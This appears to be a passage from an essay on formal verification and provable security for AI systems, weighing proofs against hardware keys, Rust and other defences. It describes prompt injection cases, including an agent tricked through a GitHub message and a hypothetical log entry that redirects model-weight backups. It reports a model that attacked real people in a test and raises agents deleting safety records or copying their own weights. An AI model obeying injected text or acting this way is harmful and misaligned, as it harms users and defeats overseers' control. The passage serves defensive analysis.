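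The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. No program broke in and no credential was false. The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and nothing recorded which it was using for a particular write. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that seL4 uses. The customer would have to hand over a capability for the output file with the request, so a customer without one for the billing file couldn't name it as the output file.

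AI agents are unusually easy to confuse in this way. A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the data, which is called prompt injection. In 2025 the company Invariant Labs demonstrated it on an agent that could read and write a programmer's projects on GitHub. The researchers posted a message with hidden instructions in a public project. When the programmer asked the agent to look through recent messages, it followed the hidden instructions and used the programmer's own valid access to read private projects and publish details from them.

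Suppose that an AI agent has an account on the example server, with permission to read the error log and to copy the weights to a backup machine. An outsider sends the model a malformed request that includes the sentence "The backup address has changed" and a new address. The server writes the request to the error log. The agent reads the log and sends the next backup to the outsider. The entry rule still holds, because the outsider never logs in and the session that reads the weights has a valid credential and the right permission. A rule that fixed the backup address in advance would have prevented the theft, but only if someone had foreseen the need for it.

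RAND's list includes prompt injection only when it makes a program run code, because RAND considered other forms less likely to play a part in stealing weights. That was reasonable in 2024, when few agents had accounts on important servers, but it is less so if AI companies let agents manage their computers.

Training a model to ignore hidden instructions helps but doesn't solve the problem. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

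Formal methods offer something better, though it is a different property from the one about logins. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced a system called CaMeL, which works roughly like this:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A separate model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs, but can't take any action.
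3. An ordinary program runs the steps and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, it checks a policy, such as a rule that private files go only to people who may already read them.

In the backup example, the new address came from the log, so a suitable policy would block sending the weights there. This applies the idea behind noninterference to agents. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it. CaMeL protects only what its policies cover, and an attacker can still make the agent give the user a misleading summary.

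An agent can also misuse its access when no outsider has confused it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a test score. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July test in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, invalidly, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

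The entry rule doesn't restrict what such a model does with a valid account. The model could delete safety records, sabotage an experiment or copy its own weights if its permissions allow it. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that the entry rule was never meant to cover this. They want separate proofs about the AI itself, for example that it never lies or escapes.

The login rule does help protect machines on which the model has no account, because there a misbehaving agent is an outsider. If the systems that monitor the agent and can shut it down have verified logins, the agent can't tamper with them by finding a flaw. This is a stronger argument for the proposal than the risk of stolen weights, because the agent is already inside the company's network and may be better at finding flaws than any employee.

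### Other uses of the effort

At the older prices, verifying a program the size of OpenSSH would cost tens of millions of dollars. That money could instead be spent on several cheaper defences.

Hardware keys are the best bargain. These small devices hold a private key and sign a login only after somebody touches them. In 2022 attackers sent text messages to at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare, and three of them typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attackers couldn't get in because Cloudflare required hardware keys, which sign only for the genuine site. The same campaign succeeded against another company, Twilio. OpenSSH has supported hardware keys since 2020. They cost about $50 each, so ten administrators could have two each for $1,000. They prevent a thief from copying the key file, but malware on a laptop can still take over a session after the administrator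 logs in.

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent the kind of fault behind Heartbleed and regreSSHion. Google reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in such languages. The compiler checks for these errors, so programmers don't have to write proofs. These languages are also a good starting point for verification, because a Rust program leaves less to prove than a C program. But a safe language wouldn't have prevented the XZ back door or the flaw in firewalls that trusted a line of text in a web request, because in both cases the software ran as written.

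AI can also find and fix flaws in existing software. In a DARPA competition that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. Newer models are much better at this. But a patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Kutscher estimates that attackers on average started exploiting flaws a week before a patch existed.

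If AI finds flaws faster than people can install patches, finding more flaws doesn't help much, and software proved not to have them is worth paying for. The cost also looks smaller if many organisations share it. A verified ssh server would protect every machine that ran it, and one company or government could pay for it once, although somebody would have to maintain the proofs.

These considerations suggest that a company protecting model weights should start with hardware keys, two-person approval, a limit on outgoing data and fewer copies of the weights, because these measures are cheap and close routes that attackers could use to get around a proof. Once they are in place, unknown flaws make up a larger share of the remaining risk, especially from states, so a proof becomes more attractive.

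### What the disputants conclude

Tegmark and Omohundro make two claims about the value of provable cybersecurity. The modest claim is that getting AI to write proof-carrying code would produce "immediate improvements in AI safety" while people work on harder specifications. The sorting of RAND's list supports this, at least for the routes that depend on faulty software. The ambitious claim is that proofs are the only path to guaranteed control over very capable AI. Proofs may be the only way to get a guarantee, but people accept less than a guarantee from almost everything else they rely on, and even a server proved secure leaves twenty of the routes on RAND's list open.

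Goldhaber's position is easier to defend. In their 2024 post, he and Omohundro write that more provably secure infrastructure would leave less for misused or rogue AI to attack and would make an AI takeover more difficult. This is a claim about degree, so the proof doesn't have to cover everything. Another participant in the discussion of the post calls the programme a largely "swiss cheesey" worldview, after the idea that several layers of defence, each with holes in different places, can stop what no single layer would. Proofs fit this picture well because they fail for different reasons from the other layers. An administrator can make mistakes when tired or be deceived by a caller, neither of which affects a proof, but an alert administrator may notice an attack that the specification left out.

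Hatfield-Dodds agrees with more of this than the title of his talk suggests. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that he quite likes formal verification and is broadly a fan of using AI to write verified tools. His objection is to treating those tools as a substitute for work on AI safety. He gives two reasons:

- Ordinary software won't match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people will go on using machine learning and will have to deal with its risks.
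- An AI that only answers questions is a short step from one that acts. Somebody can ask it for the best next action, carry out the answer automatically and repeat.

He also thinks that a world model and a safety specification only shift the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather people asked directly what they were worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. For the login server, proof and this kind of threat modelling are compatible. RAND's list is an example of the threat modelling he wants, and people can use it to find what the proof doesn't cover.

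Dickson expects verification to keep producing results like today's, which give useful assurance that software for cars, spacecraft or power plants is free of certain bugs but offer no guarantees about the world. This still looks right for the physical and social threats he discusses, such as dangerous DNA and misinformation. One critic replied that he had attacked the most extreme version of the proposal and passed over narrower ones, including machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. That complaint is fair, since proving this property of a login server doesn't require simulating a human body. Verification results have also improved since Dickson wrote in 2024.

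### Programmes and funding

The largest public programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, set it up. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the domain it works in, such as a power grid, and allow only those with a suitable guarantee. This plan is much closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's long-term goal than to a secure login, and it raises the problem of modelling the world.

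DARPA has continued the work it began with the helicopter. Its PROVERS programme, which started in 2024, aims to let ordinary engineers produce proofs and keep them up to date as software changes. One of its teams is working with seL4. Another DARPA programme, TRACTOR, aims to translate old C code into Rust automatically.

AI companies have mostly chosen conventional defences. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 measures, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It said these measures were not meant to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the strongest protection for algorithmic insights would need isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, and might be impossible without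 a government's help.

Formal methods are starting to be used to control AI agents. In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that checks each action an agent tries to take against rules written in Cedar, the policy language whose formal model has machine-checked proofs. The check happens outside the agent, so a prompt injection can't override the rules, although the agent can still do harm through actions they allow. No AI company appears to have published a machine-checked proof that nobody can access the servers holding its weights without valid credentials.
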